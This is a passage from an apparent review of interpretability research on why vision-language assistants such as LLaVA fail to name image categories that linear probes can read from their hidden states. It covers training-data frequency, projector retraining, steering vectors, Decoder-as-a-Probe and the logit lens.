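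The layer also matters at the last position, where the category can become harder to read as the model begins to predict the next word. Kawasaki and colleagues found document tasks in which an intermediate layer was more readable than the last. A probe score for a language model therefore means little unless the researcher gives both the layer and the position. The useful range of layers is still uncertain for images where the assistant names the wrong species. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention only on questions that the models had answered correctly, and Kaduri and colleagues measured how much of each original description survived. On images that the assistant gets wrong, the category may take a different route or arrive later.

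## Why does the assistant fail to say a category that a probe can read?

Part of the gap between the probe's accuracy and the assistant's comes from how the assistant is asked. When Zhang and colleagues had LLaVA-1.5-7B score the ImageNet category names instead of writing an answer freely, its accuracy rose from 22.8% to 47.6%, which is still about 30 points below the probe on its last layer.

Researchers have proposed three explanations. The assistant may have trained on too few images paired with the category's name. Its language model, which learned mostly from text, may be unable to use visual information in the form it receives. Or the assistant may organise images and words so differently that learning to name some categories does not help it name others.

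### Names that rarely occur in the training data

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurs in the public text data from LLaVA-1.5's two training stages. The model's free-form answers were correct for 82.7% of images when the class name occurred more than 10,000 times, and for 3.0% when it occurred fewer than 10 times.

The researchers also calculated the Spearman correlation between a class's frequency and the accuracy on that class. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

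| Model | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| CLIP | −0.13 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B after training on ImageNet labels | −0.02 | −0.03 | 0.30 |

(The table omits Stanford Cars, where the original LLaVA named no car correctly.)

CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class correlates only weakly with how often LLaVA's training text mentions that class, so the rarely mentioned classes are not simply harder to recognize. The evidence is weaker for flowers, where CLIP's accuracy correlates with mentions nearly as strongly as LLaVA's does. Some rarely mentioned flowers may also be harder to tell apart.

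A correlation can't show that missing pairs cause the failure. Names that are common in captions are probably also common in the language model's training text, and they tend to be the everyday words for things. If LLaVA answers "a dog" for every breed, it will fail on rare breed names even if it could give the right breed when asked to be more specific. The counts are also of words rather than pictures, so the count for "boxer" includes athletes.

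Zhang and colleagues' results don't support their claim that accuracy improves linearly with more data when data is measured in raw counts. The Pearson correlation, which measures how well a straight line fits, is only 0.35 on ImageNet. The Spearman correlation is nearly the same for the captions of the first training stage (0.73) and the instructions of the second (0.76), so it doesn't show which stage matters more.

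The researchers think the probe is equally accurate on rare and common names because its own training set had about the same number of images for every class. But balanced labels could not have restored information the language model had destroyed, so the result also suggests that information about rare categories reaches the last layer about as well as information about common ones. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the assistant fails to say the category because it has too many possible next words and has had too little training to align the vectors of those words with visual features.

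### Retraining the projector

Zhang and colleagues tested whether more pairs would solve the problem by turning labelled photographs into training examples, each with the image, the usual open question and the class name. They trained either the projector alone or the projector together with the language model. For the language model they used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model's fixed weights. The table shows accuracy in percent.

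| Model | ImageNet | Flowers102 | Stanford Cars | Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 22.8 | 5.9 | 0.0 | 47.1 |
| Projector retrained on class names | 85.7 | 97.6 | 90.4 | 97.5 |
| Projector and language model retrained on class names | training failed | 97.9 | 90.7 | 97.8 |
| Retrained on captions | not tested | 92.0 | 85.4 | 95.7 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 85.2 | 98.6 | 91.5 | 97.6 |

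Retraining the projector alone was enough to match a classifier trained directly on the encoder's features. The language model, including its unembedding matrix, was unchanged from LLaVA's standard training. Its vocabulary and 32 layers could therefore already produce the full labels of 196 kinds of car when the visual tokens had the right form. This is also good evidence that the language model can carry fine distinctions to the answer position, which Chandhok and colleagues had doubted. They blame the joint training of the projector and the language model, but here retraining both was hardly better than retraining the projector alone.

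The retrained model's 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet is also higher than the 77.1% that a probe reached on the original model's last layer. Retraining thus improved the category information that reaches the last layer, as well as teaching the model to name what was already readable there.

None of this shows that the original model already linked the pictures to the right names, because the training labels supply that link. ImageNet's training set contained 1.28 million labelled photographs, about 1,300 per category. If a researcher had swapped the names so that every guinea pig was labelled "violin", the projector would only need to turn patches of guinea pig into vectors that make the language model write "violin". It could probably learn to do so, but this would not show that the original model already linked guinea pigs to that word.

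Assistants can learn arbitrary names. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught them invented names for computer-generated shapes, which made the assistants much better at matching those shapes across images. A useful control when retraining on real categories would be to swap the names between categories. If the true names took far fewer examples to learn than the swapped ones, some link between category and name must have existed before retraining. Answer scoring is better evidence of such a link than retraining, because it uses no labelled images.

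The retraining does show that the training examples need not look like a classification test. For the caption experiment, GPT-4 wrote each photograph a short caption that had to include the class name, such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the type of data matters little is roughly right, but the error rate on flowers was more than three times as high after training on captions (8.0% against 2.4%). Some of these errors may be captions that left out the name, since an answer counted as correct only if it included the name.

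They also tested whether the model could connect the new names to what it knows about the things they refer to. Their dataset, ImageWikiQA, has 2,000 four-option questions, such as "What is the native region of this object?" next to a photograph of a guinea pig. The original LLaVA answered 38.0% correctly, or 55.9% when the question named the object. After its projector was retrained on ImageNet together with its original instruction data, it answered 49.8% correctly from the photograph, which closed about two thirds of the difference. The retraining therefore helped the model use its knowledge of the objects as well as name them. Scores on three general benchmarks stayed almost the same. Retraining on ImageNet alone lowered the ImageWikiQA score to 30.6%, because the model lost some of its ability to answer other kinds of question.

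### A language model that learned from text

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) explains the gap as mismatched decoding, a term from communication theory for using a receiver built for one kind of signal on another. On this view, a language model learns from text how to score the next word, so it makes poor use of differences between hidden states that text rarely produces. A probe doesn't have this problem because the researcher trains it on the image states.

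Mutual information measures what an ideal reader could extract from a hidden state. Billa replaces it with the generalised mutual information, or GMI, which measures what a reader with fixed scoring rules can extract. For a fixed question, it is the average of

log₂ [ q(y | z) / mean of q(y | z′) ]

where z is the hidden state for an image, y is the correct next word and q is the probability that the language model gives to that word. The mean is over the states z′ of other images. If the right word is no more probable with its own image than with a random one, the GMI is zero.

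Suppose half the photographs show guinea pigs and half show hamsters. The model gives "guinea pig" a probability of 10% and "hamster" 30%, whatever the photograph shows. The GMI is then zero, even if a probe separates the animals perfectly. Now suppose that "guinea pig" rises to 20% for photographs of guinea pigs and nothing else changes. The GMI is positive because the model's probabilities now depend on the animal, but the model still answers "hamster" every time. The GMI can therefore rise while answer accuracy stays the same.

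(The formula printed in the paper draws the comparison states z′ only from images with the same correct word. Such a quantity can never be positive, by a standard result called Jensen's inequality. The version above follows the paper's verbal explanation.)

Billa then limits how far the GMI for images can differ from the GMI for text:

|GMI_image − GMI_text| ≤ (1 + e^(L·D)) · L · W

L is the most that the log-probability of a word can change when the hidden state moves by one unit. D is the largest distance between typical states, and W is the average distance that the image states would have to move to become distributed like text states. The formula sets a maximum for the loss of information the model can use, so a large W allows a large loss but doesn't require one. It therefore doesn't show Billa's claim that this information falls as W grows.

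The maximum is also too high to be useful. For LLaVA, with measured values of L = 0.29, D = 28.5 and W = 46.3, it is about 75,000 bits, while choosing one of 32,000 tokens takes 15. A tighter version with a smaller D still allows hundreds of bits. Billa acknowledges that the limit is loose and uses L · W only to rank models by how much information they lose. That ranking is also unreliable. The speech assistant Qwen2-Audio lost the most, with a probe's accuracy at identifying speakers falling by 39%, but its L · W is 19.1, compared with 53.7 for an image assistant that lost nothing.

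The experiments are more informative than the theorem. Billa trained linear probes on vectors averaged over all positions at four points: the encoder's output, the projector's output, layer 16 of the language model and its last layer. Two of the five assistants process speech, and the other three process images. Prismatic-D and Prismatic-S share their design, training procedure and type of language model, but differ in their vision encoders. Prismatic-D uses DINOv2, which learned from images alone, while Prismatic-S uses SigLIP, which learned to match images with text, as CLIP did. The table shows some of the probe accuracies in percent.

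| Assistant | What the probe predicts | Encoder | Projector | Layer 16 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object category (69) | 78.4 | 77.0 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
| Prismatic-D | Object category (69) | 79.5 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 |
| Prismatic-S | Object category (69) | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Speaker (40) | 98.0 | 96.1 | 66.5 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | Spoken word (50) | 27.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 47.1 |
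| Ultravox | Speaker's emotion (6) | 67.9 | 62.1 | 60.3 | 55.7 |

In Qwen2-Audio, the words became easier for a probe to read inside the language model, and the speaker became much harder to read. One would expect this from a model that learned from text, which contains no voices. The probes' ability to read object categories hardly changed in any of the image assistants. Prismatic-S gained 1.5 points between the projector and the last layer, but repeated runs of the same probe varied by about a point. Prismatic-D gained none.

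The table therefore confirms that object categories survive, as most of the earlier probes on LLaVA suggested. It doesn't show that the language model fails to use them, because Billa did not measure how often the image assistants named the objects. Object categories are also an easy case for this explanation, since captions often mention them.

In another experiment, Billa removed directions from the projector's output along which image vectors vary at least twice as much as text vectors do. In Prismatic-D, 53 such directions accounted for 71% of the variance, and removing them lowered the language model's prediction error by 11.1%. Removing 47 directions in which text also varies had no detectable effect. Billa concludes that the variation along the 53 directions acts as noise for the language model. However, removing 53 random directions also lowered the error, by 5.1%. The error is an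 average over all the words of a text, so it could fall even if the one word for a rare breed became less likely.

The explanation fits LLaVA less well. Billa classes LLaVA's encoder as text-aligned, so it should supply information in a form that the language model can use. But nine directions that are unusual in text account for 71.9% of the variance in LLaVA's projector output, and the removal experiment did not include LLaVA.

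The only attempt to repair an assistant involved Ultravox, which processes speech. Ultravox originally identified the emotion in 17.3% of 1,002 recordings, about as often as guessing would, and mostly answered "neutral". A probe on its last layer reached 55.7%. Billa trained the language model with LoRA to name the emotion, leaving the encoder and the projector unchanged. The accuracy of the answers rose to 61.8% and that of the probe to 63.2%, while the accuracy of probes for the speaker and the words barely changed. This is good evidence that what a language model can express depends on what its training rewards. Like the retraining on ImageNet, however, Billa's training supplied labelled examples, so it can't show that the model had already linked the sound of anger to the word.

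Billa argues that no projector can make a language model sensitive to directions it has never seen, so training only the projector will not help. For image categories, the results of Zhang and colleagues contradict this conclusion, since retraining only the projector raised LLaVA's accuracy from 22.8% to 85.7%. This probably worked because the projector can move the information into directions the language model is already sensitive to, such as those that distinguish the words "guinea pig" and "hamster", without making it sensitive to new ones. The theory also allows this, because the GMI depends on the hidden states as well as the scoring rules.

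### Things without names

A good way to test whether a language model depends on words when it handles images is to compare things that have names with things that don't. Shahgir and colleagues marked a point in one image and asked assistants which of four points in a second image matched it. Some points had well-known names, such as the pedal of a bicycle, while others had no name, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. They ran similar tests with familiar shapes and random squiggles, and with celebrities and computer-generated faces.

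Their probe involves no training. It compares the hidden states of the visual tokens at the marked point with those at the four options and picks the most similar option. The gap in accuracy between the probe and the model's answers therefore can't come from training the probe on labelled examples, although the researchers reported the probe's best layer, which favours it slightly. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B in percent, where guessing gives 25%. The answer column gives the model's better score from answering directly or reasoning step by step.

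| What the assistant had to match | Best answer | Probe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points with names | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Points without names | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9 | 100 | 0.1 |
| Random squiggles | 57.1 | 86.1 | 29.0 |
| Celebrities | 85.2 | 92.8 | 7.6 |
| Unknown faces | 65.7 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The gap is much larger for points and shapes without names than for those with names, but it is almost the same for the two kinds of face. The pattern also holds for most of the other models, though in the smallest InternVL3.5 model the gap is larger for points with names. When Qwen3-VL-8B reasoned step by step about squiggles, its accuracy fell from 57.1% to 37.7%. The researchers suggest that when the model has no name to use, it invents descriptions that mislead it.

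If an assistant never learned to connect a bird species with its name, it may do no better with that species than with a squiggle that has no name. Teaching the assistants invented names for the shapes narrowed the gap, which fits this explanation. But training them directly on the matching task worked better, and their hidden states then resembled distinct words less than they did after the training on names. Language models can therefore learn to use visual differences that they have no words for, if they are trained to do so.

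### Images and words that do not line up

The paired-data explanation predicts that an assistant will fail on a category missing from its training pairs. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*. They trained three versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B, each after deleting every pair that named one of five chosen concepts or that, according to CLIP, probably showed one. Together, the three models covered 15 concepts, including zebra, pizza and violin.

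LLaVA's usual encoder has already learned from captions, so the researchers replaced it with one trained only to classify ImageNet photographs. This encoder recognized all 15 concepts, and the language model could still answer questions about them in text. The researchers then tested whether the combined model would mention the concept when it described a photograph. For comparison, they trained a small captioning model that connects an image classifier to the language model GPT-2. The table shows how often the models mentioned the concept, in percent.

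| Assistant | Trained without the concepts | Trained on all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with an image-only encoder | 21.5 | 87.3 |
| Small captioning model | 1.2 | 84.0 |

The assistants seem to fail at naming the category. One model described a zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe", so its answer evidently used information about the stripes. Another called a pizza a round pie with a crust.

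Even the 21.5% may be too high, since some pictures of the concepts probably remained in the training data. In an early run, the researchers filtered out "toothbrush" but not "tooth brush". About 20 pairs remained as a result, and the model detected toothbrushes much more often. A stricter filter roughly halved the accuracy on the missing concepts. This suggests that a few dozen pairs among more than a million can greatly help a model learn an object's name when its encoder already recognizes the object.

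Gideoni and colleagues attribute the failure to a misalignment between images and text that scaling up will not remove. Scenes that look alike can have very different captions, and scenes that look different can have similar ones. Two COCO photographs of city streets had a similarity of 0.96 when measured with an image model, but their captions had a similarity of only 0.44. Across the dataset, similarities from an image model and a text model differed about three times as much as those from two text models.

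A linear projector can send every concept's image vector to its word vector only if every linear relation among the image vectors also holds among the word vectors. If the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes", the word vectors must add up in the same way. Gideoni and colleagues tested 15,455 analogies, such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". Text models ranked the right concept among the top ten more than 75% of the time, and image models less than 45%. They conclude that no linear map can connect the image vectors to the word vectors.

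But this test rules out a linear map from words to images, whereas an assistant's projector maps images to words. If the image vectors of four concepts have no linear relation to one another, a linear map can send them to any four word vectors, even if those word vectors are linearly related. With such a map, the assistant could name every category the map was trained on. The different arrangement of images and words matters more for a category left out of training, because the projector can only place it by its relation to familiar ones. The experiment with zebras and pizzas is therefore much better evidence about naming than the analogies.

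Gideoni and colleagues also trained 37 LLaVA models with different encoders. Models whose encoders arranged images more like text did better on four benchmarks of known weaknesses, such as counting the legs of a three-legged chicken, but there was almost no such correlation on two benchmarks of visual reasoning. None of these benchmarks asks for fine-grained categories, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not shown that improving the alignment reduces the failures.

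### Where the explanations disagree

All three explanations allow a probe to succeed where the assistant fails, but they differ on which changes would help.

| | Too few pairs | Text-trained language model | Misaligned images and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining only the projector on labelled images | Restores the names | Does not restore them | Restores them for the trained categories |
| Using an encoder trained with text | Helps little with rare names | Helps a lot | Helps somewhat |
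| Where failures should concentrate | Rarely named categories | Information that text seldom expresses | Categories whose relations to others differ between images and text |

For categories, the evidence best fits the shortage of pairs. Retraining the projector restored the names, and accuracy was higher for more frequent names even though LLaVA's encoder had learned from text. The mismatched decoder better explains the loss of a speaker's voice than the failure to name a breed, because text can express a breed.

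Misalignment and a shortage of pairs could both contribute. If images and words were arranged alike, a projector trained on horses and stripes might let the assistant name a zebra without having been trained on one, and a missing pair would matter much less. If misalignment matters, then among categories with equally rare names, those whose visual neighbours differ from their neighbours in text should need more pairs. A shortage of pairs alone would not predict this difference. Zhang and colleagues did not compare classes in this way, and Gideoni and colleagues report results for missing concepts only with image-only encoders.

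A single cause may not explain the failures in every category. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) attributes failures on fine-grained categories to four combined causes: limits in how well the visual features separate the categories, weak links between category names and visual appearance, changes to the features during alignment with text, and uneven coverage of categories in training. How much each contributes probably varies between assistants. Outside researchers could count the class names in LLaVA's training data, but they can't do this for most assistants because the developers have not published the data.

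## Does the model itself use what the probe finds?

A probe learns from labelled photographs, as did the projector that Zhang and colleagues retrained. Its success could therefore mean that the assistant connects its hidden states to the category's name but fails to output it, or that the probe learned from its labels a connection the assistant lacks.

Drawing on several earlier studies, Wang and Xu (2026) argue in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* that assistants often encode visual properties correctly but fail to use them in their answers. De Senneville and colleagues are more cautious, because a model may not use the direction that a probe reads.

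Suppose the model chooses between the names "guinea pig" and "hamster" using only one number in the hidden state, which depends on the animal's ears. A probe may read a second number, which depends on the fur, and identify the animal correctly every time. If the ear number is the same for both animals, the model cannot use it to tell them apart, and only the probe links fur to the names.

If the ear number is slightly higher for guinea pigs, but not by enough to overcome a strong bias toward the word "hamster", the answers stay the same. But here the model's own weights connect the picture with the right name. It seems reasonable to say that this model knows the category, but misleading to say so of a model whose weights don't use the difference.

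Two kinds of evidence can separate these cases. A researcher can read the category with the model's own weights and no labelled photographs, as answer scoring does. If this produces the right names, they can't have come from labels. A researcher can also steer the model, which means adding a vector to its hidden states so that they resemble those of another category, and check whether its answer changes. If the model uses only the ear number, changing the fur number won't affect the answer. Steering can mislead too, because a large enough vector may change the answer even if no real photograph would change the hidden states that way.

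### Steering between ImageNet classes

*Line of Sight* combined probes with steering in LLaVA-NeXT-7B. The probes classified ImageNet photographs from one layer's hidden states, averaged over the image positions. Throughout the language model, they were about as accurate as linear classifiers trained on the output of image encoders that had been trained without labels.

To steer the model, the researchers drew 50 random pairs of ImageNet classes (200 according to the appendix). They averaged the hidden states for the photographs of each class and subtracted one average from the other. They added the difference to every image position in one layer while the model answered questions such as how large the main subject usually is. GPT-4o mini rated how far each answer had moved towards the new class and how coherent it was, and its ratings agreed well with those of human judges.

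The answers moved in the expected direction. When the photograph showed hay bales on a farm and the push was towards "pizza", the model described a picnic, keeping the outdoor setting. When the photograph showed two lions and the push was towards "backpack", it described two people in lion costumes. With a stronger push, it described two people wearing backpacks.

This is better evidence of knowledge than a probe score. The researchers used the class labels only to choose which photographs to average, and they never told the model that the added vector stood for pizza. The model produced the word itself, so it must already have connected that kind of hidden state with pizza.

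The evidence is weaker for fine-grained categories. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so about 1.4% of random pairs consist of two breeds, and 50 pairs would contain fewer than one on average. Most of the pairs were probably as different as lions and backpacks. A model could pass this test without linking a beagle's appearance to the word "beagle".

Steering worked better in early layers than in late ones. To find out why, the researchers set the hidden states of all image positions to zero at one layer at a time. This severely damaged the coherence of the model's descriptions in early layers but had a negligible effect on it after layer 12. They conclude that the information has moved to the text positions by then. But coherence measures the quality of the writing, and a model that had lost the information about the bird's species might still write a fluent description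 of a bird. The attention-blocking experiments on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which compared the content of the descriptions, suggest that image information mattered until about layer 20 of 32.

The researchers also tried to steer the model without photographs of the two classes. They used the difference between the unembedding rows of the two class names, and in another version the difference between the hidden states that the names produce as text. Neither kind of vector did better than random ones. Vectors from photographs did make the model produce the right names, so it seems to link image states to names, but the image positions probably don't represent pizza in the same way as the word "pizza". The researchers add that text-like features appear mostly in later layers, where the model no longer uses the image positions to write its description.

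Sparse autoencoders provided further evidence that the class directions belong to the model. These networks learn, without labels, to rebuild each hidden state from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The researchers trained them on 1.5 billion image and text tokens. Replacing a steering vector with a combination of 20 dictionary entries gave comparable results, whereas random vectors were much harder to approximate. Combining directions learned without category labels can therefore approximate the direction from one ImageNet class to another. The choice of the 20 entries still depended on the labels, so this doesn't show that the model combines them in the same way.

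### Using the language model as a probe

Decoder-as-a-Probe, the method of de Senneville and colleagues, builds a linear probe out of the language model itself (its "decoder"). For a fixed question, the hidden state h at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token, depends only on the visual tokens v₁ to v_N:

h = f(v₁, …, v_N)

The function f includes all the layers of the language model and is far from linear. But for images close to a given one, calculus provides a linear approximation:

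f(v′₁, …, v′_N) ≈ f(v₁, …, v_N) + Σᵢ Jᵢ(v′ᵢ − vᵢ)

Jᵢ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in h changes when one number in visual token i changes. In Qwen3-VL-4B, where both vectors have 2,560 numbers, each Jᵢ has about 6.6 million entries.

A separate matrix for each token would be hard to use, because an object can appear anywhere in an image. The researchers therefore make two assumptions. Tokens outside the object don't affect the answer, and each of the n tokens on the object has an equal share of one common effect, so Jᵢ = J/n. The sum then becomes

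Σᵢ (J/n)(v′ᵢ − vᵢ) = J(v̄′ − v̄)

where v̄ is the average of the object's tokens. Finally, they average J over several images, which gives

h ≈ b + J(v̄ − v̄₀)

where b is the average of the last hidden states and v̄₀ the average of the object vectors. (This step would be exact only if J didn't vary with the object vectors.) Multiplying by the unembedding row w_t gives the score of token t:

z_t ≈ w_t · b + (Jᵀw_t) · (v̄ − v̄₀)

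This has the form of an ordinary linear probe, with weights Jᵀw_t and offset w_t · b for each name. An ordinary probe learns its weights from labelled photographs, but these weights come from the model's derivatives and its own vector for the word. The method can therefore read names that never occurred in the images used to estimate J.

The offset was a problem because it is the score a token gets before the model takes the particular object into account. When the question was about colour, the offset made "gray" about 49 times as probable as "silver", and the image term was too weak to overcome this. The researchers therefore dropped the offset from the score and used it only to choose the candidates, keeping the 5,000 tokens with the highest offsets when they asked for an object's name. Like the guidance that Zhang and colleagues applied to LLaVA's scores, this removes the model's bias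 toward common words.

Their photographs came from Visual Attributes in the Wild, a dataset of objects with names and attributes such as colour or material. For names, they estimated J from 16 images of each of the four most common objects. They compared J with a probe trained on the same images and their labels, with the class averages of those images, and with the embedding lens, which matches visual tokens against the language model's input vectors for words. All the methods chose from a fixed list of names.

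| Method | Choosing among the four names (%) | Choosing among 1,313 other names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 86.8 | not possible |
| Class averages | 84.0 | not possible |
| Embedding lens | 61.4 | 10.6 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe | 78.7 | 24.3 |
| The model's own scores | 82.3 | 28.5 |

On the four common names, the trained probe was 4.5 points more accurate than the model. Decoder-as-a-Probe did worse than the model, as expected, because it imitates the model's answers. On the 1,313 other names, none of which appeared among the images used to estimate J, it came within about four points of the model. This shows that, for some everyday objects, the visual tokens already differ in directions that raise the score of the right word, and that these directions can be found without labels. The choice of images hardly mattered. With the same number of randomly chosen objects, the method reached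 75.5% on the four names and 25.0% on the others, although it still required the object's location in the picture.

The approximation is rough, however. On the 1,313 names, Decoder-as-a-Probe chose the same name as the model for 41.0% of the objects, far more than the 2.8% expected from always giving the model's most common answer. On the four common names, the trained probe matched the model's choices more often than Decoder-as-a-Probe did (81.5% against 75.0%). The trained probe and the model both usually chose the right name, so some of that agreement is weak evidence that they work alike.

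The results were similar in three other assistants, where the method was 3.6 to 5.2 percentage points less accurate than the model on the 1,313 names. But in Mistral's Ministral 3 8B, the method was 5.7% accurate, compared with 19.4% for the model.

These results leave open what happens when a probe can identify a species that the assistant can't name. The experiment had no trained probe to compare against on the 1,313 names, so it can't show how much more a probe trained on labels would find. An imitation of the model's answers is also a poor tool for finding knowledge the model never expresses. The version that reads names from the whole vocabulary uses only the first token of the answer, but many species and breed names take several. To cover those names, a researcher would have to ask a yes-or-no question about each one, such as "Is this a guinea pig?"

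### Why a good probe can steer badly

De Senneville and colleagues also tested whether each method's directions could change the model's answer. They added a vector, scaled to the length of the object's average token, to the visual tokens on the object, and counted a success when the model's most probable next token was the new name. The question they asked was worded differently from the one they had used to estimate J.

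| Source of the direction | Steering towards one of the four names (%) | Steering towards other names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained probe, 16 images per name | 9.7 | not possible |
| Trained probe, 256 images per name | 5.0 | not possible |
| Class averages, 256 images per name | 28.0 | not possible |
| Embedding lens | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| Decoder-as-a-Probe, 16 images per name | 43.8 | 20.7 |

The trained probe was the best at recognising the four objects but among the worst at changing the model's answer, and more training images didn't help. The model may still use the category the probe finds, because the weights that best separate two sets of hidden states needn't match the difference between them.

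For example, suppose the first number in a hidden state measures the light in the photograph, and the second equals the first plus 1 for guinea pigs or the first minus 1 for hamsters. The ideal probe subtracts the first number from the second, so its weights are −1 and 1. Replacing one animal with the other in the same light would change only the second number, but adding the probe's weights to the hidden state would change both.

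If two classes have averages μ₁ and μ₂ and the same covariance Σ, the best linear classifier has weights proportional to Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), whereas the averages differ by μ₁ − μ₂. That difference is therefore the more natural vector for steering, and it was over five times as effective as the weights of the probe trained on the same number of images. So if steering with a probe's weights fails, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the category.

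The success of Decoder-as-a-Probe also needs some caution. Its steering vector is

δ = Jᵀ(w_target − w_source)

which, according to the linear approximation, is the direction that raises the new name's score over the old one's the fastest. It would be surprising if it didn't work better than the others. A push in the direction the model is most sensitive to can change an answer even if photographs hardly vary in that direction. The reading results partly answer this objection, because the same directions also identified objects in ordinary photographs.

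The only test with species is a single example. De Senneville and colleagues used the smallest Ministral 3 model to estimate directions from 16 photographs each of several kinds of mushroom. They then altered the pixels of a photograph of a fly agaric, which is poisonous, to move the vision encoder's output towards an edible species. When shown the altered photograph, the largest Ministral 3 model described young morels. It had described the white scales and orange-red cap in the original accurately, but hadn't named the species. The example suggests that the Ministral 3 family's encoder separates these mushrooms in a way that can affect a name, but one altered photograph can't show how often this is true.

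### When the model answers and the probe fails

LLaVA's answers about synthetic scenes were a few points more accurate than a probe on its output, and other assistants show much larger gaps. De Senneville and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-4B yes-or-no questions about 570 attributes and compared its accuracy with that of three linear methods (the trained probe, the class averages and Decoder-as-a-Probe). The model was right about whether someone was laughing in 95.1% of cases, while the best linear method was right in 65.9%. For black hair, the scores were 93.9% and 61.0%. On each of the five attributes with the largest gaps, the model scored at least 93% and no linear method scored above 67%.

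The researchers suggest that averaging is one cause, because a face or hair covers only a few of a person's visual tokens. Averaging doesn't explain the two shades of blue that are also among the five. Another likely cause is that the trained probe had only 32 labelled images for each attribute, while the visual tokens have 2,560 dimensions. The information could also be in a form that no linear probe on these tokens would find, but that the language model's nonlinear layers can use.

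### Reading hidden states through the vocabulary

The logit lens also reads hidden states with the model's own weights and no labelled photographs. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, trace it to a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist about text-only models. They write it as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(h))

where W_U is the unembedding matrix and "norm" is the rescaling that the model applies before its last step. If a visual token from the middle of the network gives "feathers" a high probability, no researcher's labels connected feathers with that hidden state.

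In early layers, the lens often gives nonsense for visual tokens, even when the model can name the object a few layers later. A readable word doesn't prove that the model uses it, either. The embedding lens recognised 61.4% of the common objects in the experiment above, but its directions almost never changed an answer.

Feucht and colleagues improved the logit lens by studying how assistants read text in images (optical character recognition, or OCR). They placed random English words on ImageNet photographs and asked four assistants to transcribe them. Each layer of a language model has many attention heads, which copy information between positions. The researchers applied the logit lens to each head's output at the last position to measure the probability of the right word. Replacing the outputs of the top-scoring 10% of heads with their averages over many examples destroyed the models'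 ability to transcribe words. Disabling the same number of random heads in late layers did less damage.

The same heads also produced words for parts of images that contain no text. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote "feathers". To apply this to any hidden state without rerunning the model, they combined the heads into one matrix:

L = Σ W_O W_V

For each head, W_V selects the information to copy and W_O determines how the head writes it at its destination. Applying the logit lens to Lh instead of h gives the words that all these heads together would write if they attended to that state.

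To test this on objects, Feucht and colleagues used the COCO categories that are a single token in each model's vocabulary, 56 of 80 for Qwen3-VL. For each category, they compared photographs with and without the object and recorded the highest probability that any visual token gave to its name. The ordinary logit lens separated the two groups clearly only in late layers. With L, the separation was almost perfect from the language model's input onward. L was only slightly better than the ordinary lens at locating the object in the image.

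The researchers used written words to select the heads, so a photograph of a bird never appeared with the label "bird". The connection between a picture of feathers and the word "feathers" must therefore have come from the model itself. For common objects, this is about as strong as evidence of existing knowledge can be without intervening on the model.

They also edited the visual tokens in two Qwen3-VL models. At every layer, they removed the part of each token that pointed towards the old object and replaced it with a stronger push towards a new one. They found these directions by applying an approximate inverse of L to the unembedding row of each object's name. The approximation keeps only the strongest directions, because an exact inverse would magnify noise. Asked to describe a photograph of an ant on a plant stem, the smaller model described an iPod with a glossy, reddish-brown finish.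 In another example, a hare was described as a "Snowshoe cucumber". Across 256 ImageNet photographs, these edits worked better than edits that used the unembedding rows directly, as rated by OpenAI's o4-mini.

This helps explain why vectors from class names failed to steer LLaVA-NeXT. The model's vector for a word and its representation of the same thing in an image may lie in different directions, and both L and the Jacobian J translate between them. The token-editing experiments didn't include LLaVA-NeXT-7B, so this explanation is still a guess for that model.

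The edits had to insert the new object at several times the strength of the old one. These heads can name what is in a picture, but the models may rely mostly on other heads to do so. In Qwen3-VL-2B, disabling them didn't affect yes-or-no or numerical answers, and it harmed other answers about photographs only slightly more than disabling random heads did. Finally, all the names were single tokens, such as "feathers", so the results may not extend to more specific names, such as that of a particular warbler.

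### When encoded information reaches the answer

The clearest test of when encoded information reaches the answer concerns where objects are, not what they are. Wang and Xu showed ten open-weight assistants photographs and asked in which quadrant of the image a named object was, with four lettered options. They then used a method called direction patching. In a given layer, they averaged the hidden states at the word for the object over photographs with the object in the same quadrant. For a photograph with the object in one quadrant, they moved the hidden state at that word towards the average of another:

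h ← h + α(C_target − C_source)

Here C is the average for a quadrant and α sets the strength, usually 5. They computed the averages from photographs not used in the test. If the model uses this information, its answer should change to the target quadrant. To measure how many changes would occur anyway, they repeated the test with random vectors of the same length and subtracted the result.

The table shows some of the results. The columns on changed answers give the largest excess over random vectors in any layer, in percentage points. The last column shows accuracy when the model wrote its full answer under the letter-only instruction, before and after the shift.

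| Assistant | Changed answers, "Answer with only the letter" | Changed answers, "Let's think step by step" | Accuracy of full answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Janus-Pro-7B | 32.5 | 0.0 | 50.0 → 50.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.6 | 0.0 | 77.5 → 56.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 16.8 | 0.6 | 55.8 → 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6 | 12.0 | 74.2 → 53.6 |
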